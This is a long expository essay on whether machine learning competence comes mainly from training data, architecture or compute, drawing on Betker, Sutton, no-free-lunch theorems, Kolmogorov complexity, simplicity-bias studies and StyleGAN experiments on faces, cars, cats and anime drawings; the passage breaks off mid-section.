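# General learning methods and the source of competence: training data, network design and safety

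## What is being claimed, and the parts of a learning system

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples. To make software that draws human faces, a programmer writes a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the output resembles a collection of face photographs. She does not specify what a face looks like. Chatbots, image generators and many game-playing programs are made this way. Researchers disagree about where these programs' ability comes from. Some think the examples account for nearly all of it, and that the design of the procedure mostly affects how much training costs. Others give more of the credit to the design or to the amount of computation.

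StyleGAN, an image generator from the chip company NVIDIA, appears to support the first view. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) trained it on 70,000 photographs of faces, and it produced convincing portraits of people who do not exist. They then used the same setup to train separate networks on photographs of cars, cats and bedrooms, changing little beyond the picture size and the length of training. Each network produced images of its subject, although nobody had programmed in facts such as that cars have wheels. In their released code, a user switches subjects by editing a few lines of the training script.

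### The parts

The *data* are the examples a system learns from. A *domain* is a kind of data with its own regularities, such as face photographs, English text or DNA. A computer needs all data as numbers, and *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) describes the usual encodings: a picture is a grid with three colour values at each point, a video is a stack of such grids, and a sound recording is a long row of measurements for each audio channel. Once everything is an array of numbers, a procedure built for pictures can also run on sound, though it may not learn anything useful there.

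The *architecture* is the layout of a network's computations, set before any training. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear functions in between, and the architecture determines which numbers are combined. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, so it processes a nose on the left much like one on the right. A transformer lets each piece of the input use information from every other piece. The architecture determines what a network could learn to do and makes some things easier to learn than others.

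The *objective* is a formula that scores the network's output, and the *optimizer* is the rule for improving the score. Nearly everyone uses some version of stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small random batch of examples, works out whether raising each adjustable number slightly would help or hurt the score, moves each one a little in the better direction, and repeats, often millions of times. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations training takes, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). The compute available limits how big the network can be and how long it can train. For the face generator, Karras and colleagues give a training time of about six and a half days on eight graphics processors, or 41 days on one.

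Training produces the *weights*, which are the adjustable numbers at their final values. The face generator has 26.2 million of them, and a large language model has hundreds of billions.

The *training procedure* is everything the developers fix before the data arrive: the architecture, objective, optimizer, their settings, and the preprocessing of the examples. *Competence* is what a trained model can do on examples outside its training set. A program that stored all 70,000 photographs and displayed one at random would show realistic images but have no competence in this sense.

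### How three kinds of model learn

StyleGAN is a *generative adversarial network*, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. It has two networks. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives a picture, sometimes a real one from the data and sometimes one from the generator, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between them. One step adjusts the discriminator to tell the two sources apart better, and the next adjusts the generator so that the discriminator rates its pictures as more likely to be real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to police and counterfeiters, each improving under pressure from the other. Formally the two networks play a game over one quantity,

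$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{noise}}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where $D(x)$ is the discriminator's probability for picture $x$ and $G(z)$ is the picture that the generator makes from noise $z$. After training, the developers keep the generator and can throw the discriminator away.

A *diffusion model* learns to undo damage. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe two processes running in opposite directions, one from data to noise and one back. The first needs no learning. At step $t$ a program shrinks the picture's values slightly and adds a little random noise,

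$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\, x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the fresh noise and $\beta_t$ is a small number that the developers choose in advance. After enough steps no trace of the picture is left. In training, the network sees a picture at some random stage of ruin and has to estimate the noise in it; the objective is the size of its error. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise bit by bit. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), this recipe now underlies the leading generators of images, audio and video.

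A *next-token language model* is trained to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training objective is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, which is near zero when that probability is close to one and large when it is close to zero. To generate text, the program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, applies this objective to text collected in bulk. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, outlines later stages in which the model is trained on feedback from people and, increasingly, other AI systems, and then practices specific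 tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), after which the weights stay frozen. The method of predicting the next token is not specific to language. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) covers a family of models that produce pictures the same way, predicting each pixel or image token from the earlier ones.

None of these objectives mentions faces, cars or grammar. All of them reward a match with the data, whatever the data happen to be. For adversarial networks there is even a proof. Goodfellow and colleagues first show that the best possible discriminator outputs

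$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_G$ are how often a picture turns up in the data and in the generator's output. If the generator makes some picture twice as often as the data contain it, the best answer is one third, and training pushes the generator to make it less often. The game has a single optimum, where the two frequencies agree for every picture and the discriminator can do no better than one half. Architecture appears nowhere in that result.

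This result supports the case for data less strongly than it appears to. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and Goodfellow and colleagues say that real networks cover only a limited family of distributions and lack the guarantee. The training set is also finite, and a generator that perfectly matched a set of 70,000 photographs would only reproduce those photographs. A generator that draws new faces has therefore not reached the optimum on its training set, and how it misses could well depend on the architecture.

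### Betker on data, Sutton on compute

The boldest case for data is a short blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). James Betker wrote it after almost a year at OpenAI, where he had trained many generative models. He reports that his models approximated their datasets, down to incidental habits such as which photographs people are likely to take. He argues that "pretty much every model" ends up at the same point if it has the same data, enough weights and enough training time. He gives two examples, both about images. He says large convolutional diffusion models produce the same images as generators that use a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches. He also says models that generate an image piece by piece produce the same images as diffusion models.

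Betker concludes from this that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves. He treats everything else, including the architecture, settings and optimizer, as a means of using compute efficiently to approximate that dataset. On his account, people who speak of "ChatGPT" or "Claude" are referring to a dataset, not a set of weights.

Betker gives no measurements. He doesn't name a dataset, show pictures side by side, or say how many runs he compared or how close two images must be to count as the same. He may still be right, since someone who trains models all day at a leading laboratory sees things that outsiders do not. Other practitioners took notice, including the programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the core of the post on his blog in April 2024. But the post is testimony, and its conclusion is broader than its evidence. The examples are image generators, while the conclusion covers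 chatbots. Engineers had also already selected the designs he mentions because they work well on pictures, so agreement among them is weak evidence about designs that nobody kept. The proviso about enough weights and training time also makes the claim hard to refute, since a defender can respond to any disagreement between two models by saying that one of them needed longer training.

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* makes a similar argument about the history of the field, linking each milestone to the first large-scale use of a new source of data: the labelled photographs of ImageNet, then the web, then human feedback, then automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. The pattern is suggestive, but new methods and bigger computers arrived at about the same times, so the chronology cannot separate their effects from those of the data. In a look back at a decade of image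 generation, Shirvani credits algorithms, data and compute together.

Like Betker's post, the better-known essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) plays down clever design. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He targets *domain-specific design*, meaning knowledge of one domain that people build into the procedure by hand. Such knowledge helps at first, he writes, but then progress stalls, and a cruder method overtakes as computation gets cheaper. In chess, many researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 was based on massive search. Go followed the same course two decades later.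 In speech recognition, statistical methods won out over systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that assume little more than convolution and a few invariances replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton and Betker both distrust hand-built knowledge, but they agree on little else. Sutton hardly mentions data; training sets come up once, in the passage on speech. By his account, learning played no large part in the 1997 chess program, so a dataset can't explain its strength. In Go, programs generated their own experience by playing themselves, which turns compute into data. More importantly, Sutton argues that the choice of method matters enormously, because search and learning keep improving as computation grows and other methods don't. Betker holds that the choice of method makes little difference once the dataset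 is fixed. A reader could accept Sutton's argument and still expect two general methods to learn quite different things from the same text. Someone persuaded by Betker might devote a career to hand-picking better data, which Sutton does not recommend.

Sutton and Betker differ even more on language models, whose essence Betker takes to be the human text they are trained on. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the common view that these models vindicate Sutton's essay. Sutton only half agreed. He said they exploit massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them.

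### Three claims that need different evidence

The face, car and cat generators invite three conclusions, and people slide between them.

*Procedure generality* is the claim that one training procedure works on many domains when a new model is trained from scratch on each. StyleGAN supports this directly, but only across kinds of photograph. Refuting the claim would require many domains where the procedure keeps failing despite plentiful data and compute, while a specialised design succeeds on the same data. A single such domain would only narrow the claim.

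*Transfer* is the claim that weights learned in one domain help in another. The StyleGAN runs don't test this, because each generator was trained from scratch, so the cat model used nothing learned from faces. Researchers can test it by training an already trained network further on data from a new domain and comparing it with a network of the same design trained on that data from random weights. If the first network learns no faster and ends up no better, transfer has failed for that pair of domains.

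*Data determination* is Betker's claim that models with enough capacity and training, given the same data, end up behaving the same whatever their architecture. The claim would be refuted if two large models with different architectures, trained on the same data until they stopped improving, still responded differently to new inputs. The difference would have to be larger than that between two training runs of a single architecture with different random starting weights, since even those never match exactly. Fixing the model size and the stopping rule in advance prevents defenders of the claim from dismissing the result by saying the models needed longer training.

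The opening example cannot support data determination, because it held the procedure fixed and varied the data. Testing Betker's claim requires holding the data fixed and varying the procedure. Karras and colleagues did this on a small scale and found that a redesigned generator made better pictures from the same face photographs. A defender of Betker would reply that both versions were small and that more weights and training might have closed the gap, but that would need an experiment to test.

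### Where competence resides

The question of where a model's competence resides has two meanings, one of them physical. Physically, the competence is in the weights together with the architecture, which specifies how to combine them. Karras and colleagues offer their trained face generator as a downloadable file of 26 million weights. With that file and the accompanying code, a computer that has never held a training photograph can draw faces, and it could still do so if NVIDIA deleted every photograph. The competence is therefore not in the dataset, and Betker's remark that "Claude" refers to a dataset is false if taken physically.

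Betker is presumably making a causal claim about which ingredient, if changed, would change the system's competence. The answer depends on the change. If an image generator is trained on cars instead of faces, it draws cars. If it gets a thousandth of the compute, it draws smudges, whatever photographs it was trained on. If its architecture is scrambled badly enough, it may also draw nothing recognisable. Since every ingredient is necessary, the question of which one is responsible has no clear answer until someone specifies what varies, over what range, and what stays fixed. In these terms, Betker's claim is that switching between the architectures people actually use has little effect on behaviour at sufficient scale, while changing the dataset changes nearly everything.

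The two readings also imply different places to intervene. A company that wants a model without some dangerous skill can try to keep the relevant material out of the training data, but this works only to the extent that the causal claim about data is true. Once a model has learned the skill, the skill is in its weights, and removing the material from the dataset does not change existing copies of the model.

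## Theory: what no-free-lunch theorems allow a general method to do

The no-free-lunch theorems appear to rule out procedure generality, the claim that one training procedure works across many domains. Wolpert (1996) proved the best-known of these theorems in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, there are as many problems on which the first makes fewer errors as problems on which the second does. Wolpert counted errors only on examples outside the training set, so memorising the training examples doesn't improve an algorithm's result.

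### Working the theorem by hand

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner receives six kinds with their correct labels and has to label the other two. Suppose it labels the seventh "not tasty" and the eighth "tasty". The correct labels for those two kinds could be any of four combinations.

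| True label of the seventh | True label of the eighth | Learner's error |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty | not tasty | 1/2 |
| not tasty | tasty | 0 |
| tasty | not tasty | 1 |
| tasty | tasty | 1/2 |

The average error is one half. A different pair of guesses moves the zero to another row and leaves the average alone. If the first six bowls were all bad, a learner that extends the pattern and one that bets against it still tie. The same holds whatever the six labels were, so the average over all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds is also one half:

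$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim \text{uniform}}\big[\text{error of } A \text{ outside the training set}\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $f$ is the true labelling and $A$ is any learner. The result extends to noisy labels and to any larger finite set of examples.

Wolpert's favourite illustration is cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning algorithms. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the candidate with the fewest errors on the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the candidate with the most errors, yet by the theorem it chooses the better algorithm just as often.

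### The assumption of a random world

The result depends on the calculation's assumption that all 256 labellings are equally likely. Under this assumption, six known labels carry no information about a seventh, just as six coin tosses carry none about the next. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which someone who holds the uniform assumption has seen a million 1s in a row and must still consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. Critics objected as early as 1995 that the assumption describes a universe in which learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners perform equally well there.

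Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms and doesn't believe that real problems follow it. In his account, an algorithm's performance is calculated by multiplying the probability of meeting each possible problem by how well the algorithm does on it, then adding up the results. An algorithm succeeds when it is "aligned" with the problems that turn up. He adds that showing real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't by itself favour a particular algorithm. Many non-uniform distributions favour anti-cross-validation.

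This is logically correct, but it doesn't make all algorithms equally sensible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has given no reason to weight all problems, or all distributions over problems, equally, and that it is up to him to find one. They still accept that for every learner that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. This weaker claim doesn't require weighting the problems.

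### A task for every learner to fail

The weaker statement has a precise textbook form, and Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote out its proof for Isabelle, a program that checks every step. Let a learner $A$ receive a training set $S$ of $m$ labelled examples from a domain with more than $2m$ possible examples. Then there is a source of examples $D$ that some predictor labels without error, and yet

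$$P_{S \sim D^m}\!\left(L_D(A(S)) > \tfrac{1}{8}\right) \ge \tfrac{1}{7},$$

where $L_D$ is the error rate on examples from $D$. In other words, the learner gets more than an eighth of examples wrong at least one time in seven, on a task that another learner could do perfectly. The size condition excludes very little, since possible photographs vastly outnumber any training set.

The proof reuses the averaging trick, this time over every way of labelling a set of $2m$ possible examples. The training set contains at most $m$ of them, so at least half are missing. For any missing example, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that example. Both give the learner the same training data, so it makes the same prediction and is wrong about that example under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the error is therefore one half on missing examples and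 at least one quarter overall. At least one labelling must have an expected error as high as this average, and for that labelling the error exceeds one eighth with probability at least one seventh.

This version of the theorem does not depend on the world being random, because the proof averages over tasks only to show that there is one on which the method does badly. It does not establish whether anyone will ever encounter that task.

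### Random data cannot be compressed

Goldblum and his co-authors Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Andrew Gordon Wilson argue that the problems people care about look nothing like random ones. They measure the difference with *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. A million 1s have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity near one million, and a simple count shows why. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ programs of at most $n-k$ bits, and each program outputs at most one string. For a string drawn uniformly at random,

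$$P\big(K(x) \le n-k\big) \le 2^{1-k}.$$

Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings can be compressed by 20 bits or more. A dataset is also a string, so almost all datasets drawn from a uniform distribution are incompressible.

No program can compute $K$ in general, but the size of a compressed file plus the code that unpacks it gives an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled it, the same method compressed it only to 837 megabytes, which means that much of the saving came from order in the text rather than from wasteful storage. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes, and to 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. The probability that a uniformly random dataset of the reviews' original size would compress as far as the reviews did is below $10^{-1{,}292{,}913{,}987}$.

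### A classifier is a compressor

Those figures concern the raw text and sound, whereas a classifier has to learn labels. Imagine that two people both have a set of photographs and only one has the labels. If both also have a classifier that gives each label $y$ a probability $p(y|x)$ for photograph $x$, the first can send the labels very cheaply. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, spends about $-\log_2 p(y|x)$ bits on each true label, which is close to zero when the classifier was confident and right. If the second person lacks the classifier, the first has to send that too. Dividing the total by the number of examples $n$ gives the inequality on which the paper's argument rests:

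$$\frac{1}{n}K(Y|X) \;\le\; \frac{\text{CE}}{\ln 2} + \frac{K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + c}{n}.$$

The left side is the complexity of all the labels $Y$ given the inputs $X$, divided by the number of labels. CE is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$ for the true label, $K(p)$ is the length of the shortest program for the classifier, and $c$ is a small constant. If a classifier always gives the true label a probability of 0.9, then 100,000 labels, half "yes" and half "no", take about 15,200 bits to encode instead of 100,000. The classifier therefore compresses the labels as long as its own description fits into roughly 10 kilobytes.

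Ordinary networks are much bigger than that, so Goldblum and colleagues let training adjust only a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, which they then rounded. With these networks they compressed the labels of most of the tables they tried, and of two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Read in the other direction, the inequality yields a new no-free-lunch theorem. A classifier that gives each of $C$ classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of exactly $\ln C$, so $\ln C - \text{CE}$ measures its advantage over guessing. If the labels are uniformly random, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier satisfies

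$$\frac{\ln C - \text{CE}}{\ln 2} \;\le\; \frac{c + \log_2\tfrac{1}{\delta} + 2\log_2 K(p) + K(p)}{n}.$$

The right side shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, unless the classifier grows with it. Wolpert's theorem concerns an average over datasets, but this one holds for nearly every random dataset individually, and even for the training examples. A network can beat guessing on random labels only if it is large enough to store them. A learner can therefore do little better than guessing on almost all possible datasets and still do well on most of the datasets people collect.

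### Vision networks on tables, and language models before training

To find out how far one bias can stretch, Goldblum and colleagues took tables about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks and turned each row into a small grey picture, one pixel per feature. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network on the pictures. Such a network has locality built in, the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, and here that assumption was false. The networks predicted well anyway. The researchers also computed a guaranteed ceiling on the error, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

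$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$R(h)$ is the error of trained network $h$ on new data, $\hat{R}(h)$ is its error on the training data, and $K_p(h)$ is a variant of its Kolmogorov complexity. The ceiling came close to the measured error, so the short description of the trained networks accounts for nearly all of their success on new rows. This is good evidence for procedure generality, since each network was trained from scratch on its own table. It is also evidence that a vision network is far from useless for tables, but not that it is a good choice for them.

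The experiment on language models provides weaker evidence than its presentation suggests. Goldblum and colleagues report that GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, has a simplicity bias even with random weights. They had untrained copies generate 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the block that a program would have to repeat to produce it. Coin tosses average 98.36, and the untrained models averaged 98.00. With so many samples the difference is statistically beyond doubt, but it is tiny. Pretrained versions averaged between 60.81 for the smallest model and 46.34 for the largest. Training on text therefore accounts for about 99% of the drop, which supports those who attribute competence to the training data. However, an untrained network's output is only an indirect sign of which rule training will settle on, and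 a slight initial bias could still affect that outcome.

### Choosing a model by testing it

Suppose that different problems do need different models. A general method could then include the choice itself, with cross-validation in place of an expert. The obvious worry is that the best of many candidates may have won by luck. If a researcher compares $N$ models on $n$ held-out examples, the winner's error on new data exceeds its held-out error, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by no more than

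$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 million models and 20,000 examples, this comes to about 2.4 percentage points at 99% confidence (Goldblum and colleagues give a looser bound of 3.4). The number of models affects the bound only through its logarithm, so ten quadrillion models would raise the 2.4 points to 3.2.

Anti-cross-validation is still not refuted. In a random world, all 100 million models would score about 50% on the held-out examples, and the winner would score about 50% on new ones. The bound guarantees that the held-out score is accurate, provided new examples come from the same source, but it can't guarantee that any candidate is good. Training 100 million networks is also infeasible.

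Goldblum and colleagues also tried combining just two models, the small convolutional network GoogLeNet and a large vision transformer. They mixed the models' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer. The mixture scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.0% for the transformer alone, and 81.1% on the much larger ImageNet, compared with 69.8% for GoogLeNet alone. On CIFAR-100 it scored about three points below GoogLeNet. One learner can therefore do fairly well on both small and large datasets, though in this case it does so because people put two designs into it.

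### The ideal general learner

Taken to its limit, the idea is to consider every possible program at once. Ray Solomonoff worked this out around 1960. His method, *Solomonoff induction*, starts with all programs that could have generated the data, discards each one whose output contradicts the data so far, and lets the survivors vote on what comes next. A program of $|p|$ bits has a vote of weight $2^{-|p|}$, so short programs dominate. The probability of a sequence beginning with $x$ is

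$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, \text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|},$$

and the predicted chance that the next symbol is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, up to a normalisation. If any computable process generates the data, the method's total expected error, even over an endless sequence, stays below a finite limit that depends on the complexity of the process. Nobody needs to know whether the data are text, sound or weather.

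No computer can run it, because finding the surviving programs requires knowing what every program will output. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general procedure can tell these from programs that are merely slow.

No computable substitute can have the same guarantee. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that runs the predictor at every step and then outputs the opposite of its prediction. The predictor is wrong every time, even though this program is only a few lines longer than the predictor itself. Restricting attention to problems with short descriptions therefore doesn't produce a universal learner, because every computable learner still fails on some of them. Transformers are also limited because they do a bounded amount of computation on each input, and Goldblum and colleagues point out that this excludes many short algorithms that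 would generalise well.

Even the ideal method has a bias that doesn't come from data, because someone has to choose the programming language in which to measure length. Changing the language alters every complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. This difference hardly matters after a long run of data but can decide the prediction after a short one. Wolpert similarly objects that attempts to refute his theorems with algorithmic information theory assume a particular distribution over problems and then show that some algorithms do better under it. He is right about that, although a preference for short programs seems a much more reasonable assumption than a random world.

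### Where the simplicity bias comes from

Researchers have often attributed the simplicity bias of real networks to gradient descent. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in untrained networks. They gave small networks random weights, ran each one on a grid of two-dimensional inputs and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. They then measured the image's complexity, for instance by how much high-frequency variation it contained and how well it compressed.

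The activation function, the nonlinear step between a network's layers, strongly affected how complex the pictures were. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Virtually all random ReLU networks gave smooth, simple pictures, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With sine, Gaussian or tanh functions, the pictures became much more complex as depth or weights increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, tended to make the pictures simpler. Multiplying internal signals together, as transformers do, tended to make them more complex. Adding width had no effect. When Teney and colleagues swapped activation functions in an untrained GPT-2, the complexity of its output changed in broadly similar ways.

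Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards any frequency. With random weights, the pictures it produced looked like white noise. Gradient descent could fit it to the training data, but it was practically useless on new examples. Earlier researchers had found that ordinary networks generalise well even when their weights are drawn at random until some fit the training data. The unbiased network did not generalise well under the same procedure. Fitting the data is therefore not enough for generalisation, and gradient descent is not what makes ordinary networks generalise. Teney and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent contributes nothing, and most of their networks were very small.

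A simplicity bias hurts when the true rule is jagged. One experiment used three versions of a task based on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so a small change in the input can flip the answer. ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly in all three versions but generalised only in the smoothest. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three after tuning. Each rule can be written as a one-line program, so ReLU networks favour something closer to smoothness than to Solomonoff's short programs. This weakens the argument that compressible data are enough for a standard network to succeed.

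A year later, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fitted the activation function to data, representing it as a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce error on held-out examples.

For classifying images, the learned curves barely beat ReLU, and a search that started from ReLU ended near GELU, a smooth variant that engineers already use. Teney and colleagues suspect this is because the field chose its standard parts largely by trial and error on image tasks. The gains were larger elsewhere. On 16 tables, plain ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that splits data by yes-or-no questions, and learned curves closed the gap. On 22 arithmetic and similar algorithmic tasks, a single curve learned from all of them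 raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. The networks were small and simple, so the size of the gains may not carry over to large modern ones.

One of their experiments bears on Betker's claim that the dataset fixes behaviour. Each training picture joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and either half was enough to determine the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit, and they did no better than chance on test pictures where only the photograph was informative. Networks trained on the same data with a different activation function relied more on the photograph. Betker could reply that this difference depended on stopping early, since after enough training the networks came to rely mainly on the digit again.

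### What the data leave open

The oatmeal example shows the main difficulty for data determination. Two learners can agree on all six known bowls and disagree about the other two, and the six labels don't determine which learner is right. Betker's claim therefore can't hold for learners in general. It could still hold for the architectures engineers use, if those share a bias. The findings on ReLU-like functions, residual connections and layer normalisation make this plausible, since most modern networks contain all three. But then, when two architectures reach the same result from the same data, it is partly because of the components they share.

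Learning the bias from data, as with the activation curves, still requires a bias in the outer loop. People chose that loop and its rule of keeping whatever works on held-out examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue more generally that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that somebody selected. Theory can justify a method relative to those candidates, but selecting them needs a separate justification. Wolpert remarks that nobody in science disputes the assumption behind held-out testing, although nobody has managed to state it mathematically.

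A general method is therefore possible if real problems share enough structure for one bias to suit most of them. Goldblum and colleagues concede that no proof can establish this for all real datasets. Their examples tend to support it, but people mostly assemble datasets when they expect to find a pattern, so these examples probably overstate how well one method would do on problems in general.

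## Experiments that keep the procedure and change the data

The no-free-lunch theorems don't determine how many real domains one procedure can handle, so researchers test this by experiment. They fix a procedure, train a model from scratch on each of several datasets, and score the results. They have tried photographs, drawings, speech, DNA and video games, among other things. The procedure usually works, but it also usually needs more manual work on each dataset than summaries of the experiments suggest.

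### How StyleGAN builds a picture

Older image generators take in a list of random numbers at the first layer and turn it into a picture layer by layer. In StyleGAN, every picture starts from the same block of numbers, a 4-by-4 grid with 512 values at each point, which the network learns during training. A separate *mapping network* of eight layers turns 512 random numbers into 512 others, which are used to compute settings, called a *style*, for each layer of the main network. The main network has 18 layers, two at each grid size, and the grid doubles in width and height from 4 by 4 up to 1,024 by 1,024.

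Each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, and a style sets how much each map counts. Karras and colleagues use the operation

$$\text{AdaIN}(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{y}) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{\mathbf{x}_i-\mu(\mathbf{x}_i)}{\sigma(\mathbf{x}_i)} + y_{b,i},$$

which subtracts the mean $\mu$ of feature map $\mathbf{x}_i$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $y_{s,i}$ and an offset $y_{b,i}$ taken from the style. The same operation at the next layer overrides that scale and offset, so each style controls a single convolution. The network also adds fresh noise to every point of the grid after each convolution, and it comes to use this noise for details such as the position of individual hairs.

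Nothing in the design refers to faces, and the layers came to control different features depending on the training data. In the face generator, the coarse styles, applied at the smallest grid sizes, control pose, face shape and whether the person wears glasses, while the fine styles, applied at the largest sizes, mostly control colour. In the bedroom generator, the coarse styles control the camera's viewpoint, the middle ones the furniture, and the fine ones colours and materials. The noise moves people's hairs around, changes the fabrics in bedrooms and the headlamps on cars, and repositions cats' paws. The researchers were somewhat surprised that it never seems to turn a car's wheels. The design does assume that a picture has a coarse layout with finer detail inside it, but that is true of all four subjects.

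### Faces, bedrooms, cars and cats

The usual score for image generators is the *Fréchet inception distance*, or FID. A program runs real and generated pictures through an existing image classifier and records the signals near its last layer. It then compares the two sets of records:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

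where $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance for the real pictures, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those for the generated ones. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets of statistics match.

| Subject | Picture size | Pictures shown in training, with repeats | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,024 × 1,024 | 25 million | 4.40 |
| Bedrooms | 256 × 256 | 70 million | 2.65 |
| Cars | 512 × 384 | 46 million | 3.27 |
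| Cats | 256 × 256 | 70 million | 8.53 |

These scores are only roughly comparable because the picture sizes differ. A generator also scores better the more closely its pictures match the training data, flaws included. Bedrooms have the best score, but Karras and colleagues find severe compression damage in many of the generated bedrooms, which the network learned to reproduce from low-quality training photographs. Because the generated pictures are compared with the training pictures themselves, a generator that memorised the training set would score very well.

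The results were worst for cats, which Karras and colleagues attribute to the variety of poses, zoom levels and backgrounds. A February 2019 post on the blog AI Weirdness reported that the cat generator's output included blocky white meme captions, attempts at the Shutterstock watermark, and many cats resembling Grumpy Cat, one famous animal. The generator also drew people, very badly. The post concluded that the difference between this network and the one that draws convincing portraits was "all in the training data", which is close to right for two networks with the same design.

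The face photographs, however, had been prepared much more carefully. Karras and colleagues collected them from the photo site Flickr, and a program aligned and cropped them so that the features sat in roughly the same place in each one, which left the network less to learn. Automatic filters then removed some of the pictures, and paid workers took out the remaining statues, paintings and photographs of photographs.

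Tuning mattered too. On the face photographs, adjustments to the previous generator, ProGAN, cut the FID from 8.04 to 5.25. They included smoother resizing, a different loss function and about twice as much training. The whole style-based redesign then lowered the score by less, to 4.40. For an older collection of celebrity portraits, the researchers kept the previous loss function and lowered the learning rate, which worked better there. Settings developed on faces nevertheless did well on bedrooms, cars and cats.

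### Anime faces

Photographs of cars and faces share many features, such as soft shading and texture nearly everywhere, so drawings are a harder test. *Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN*, a tutorial by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, describes several years of trying to make neural networks draw faces in the style of Japanese animation.

Branwen started around 2015 with an early adversarial network called DCGAN and 5,000 to 10,000 pictures of a single character. The network produced reddish blobs and then broke down. He suspected he had too few pictures, so he assembled a much larger collection from Danbooru, an online archive of anime art, and tried about a dozen other designs. He couldn't get some of them running, and two needed more computing power than he had. Most of the rest broke down after a day or two, drew one face over and over, or never got past blurry images. The eyes often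 didn't match, though each was a plausible colour on its own. He began to wonder whether convolutional networks, which all the designs used, were unable to produce sharp lines and flat areas of colour.

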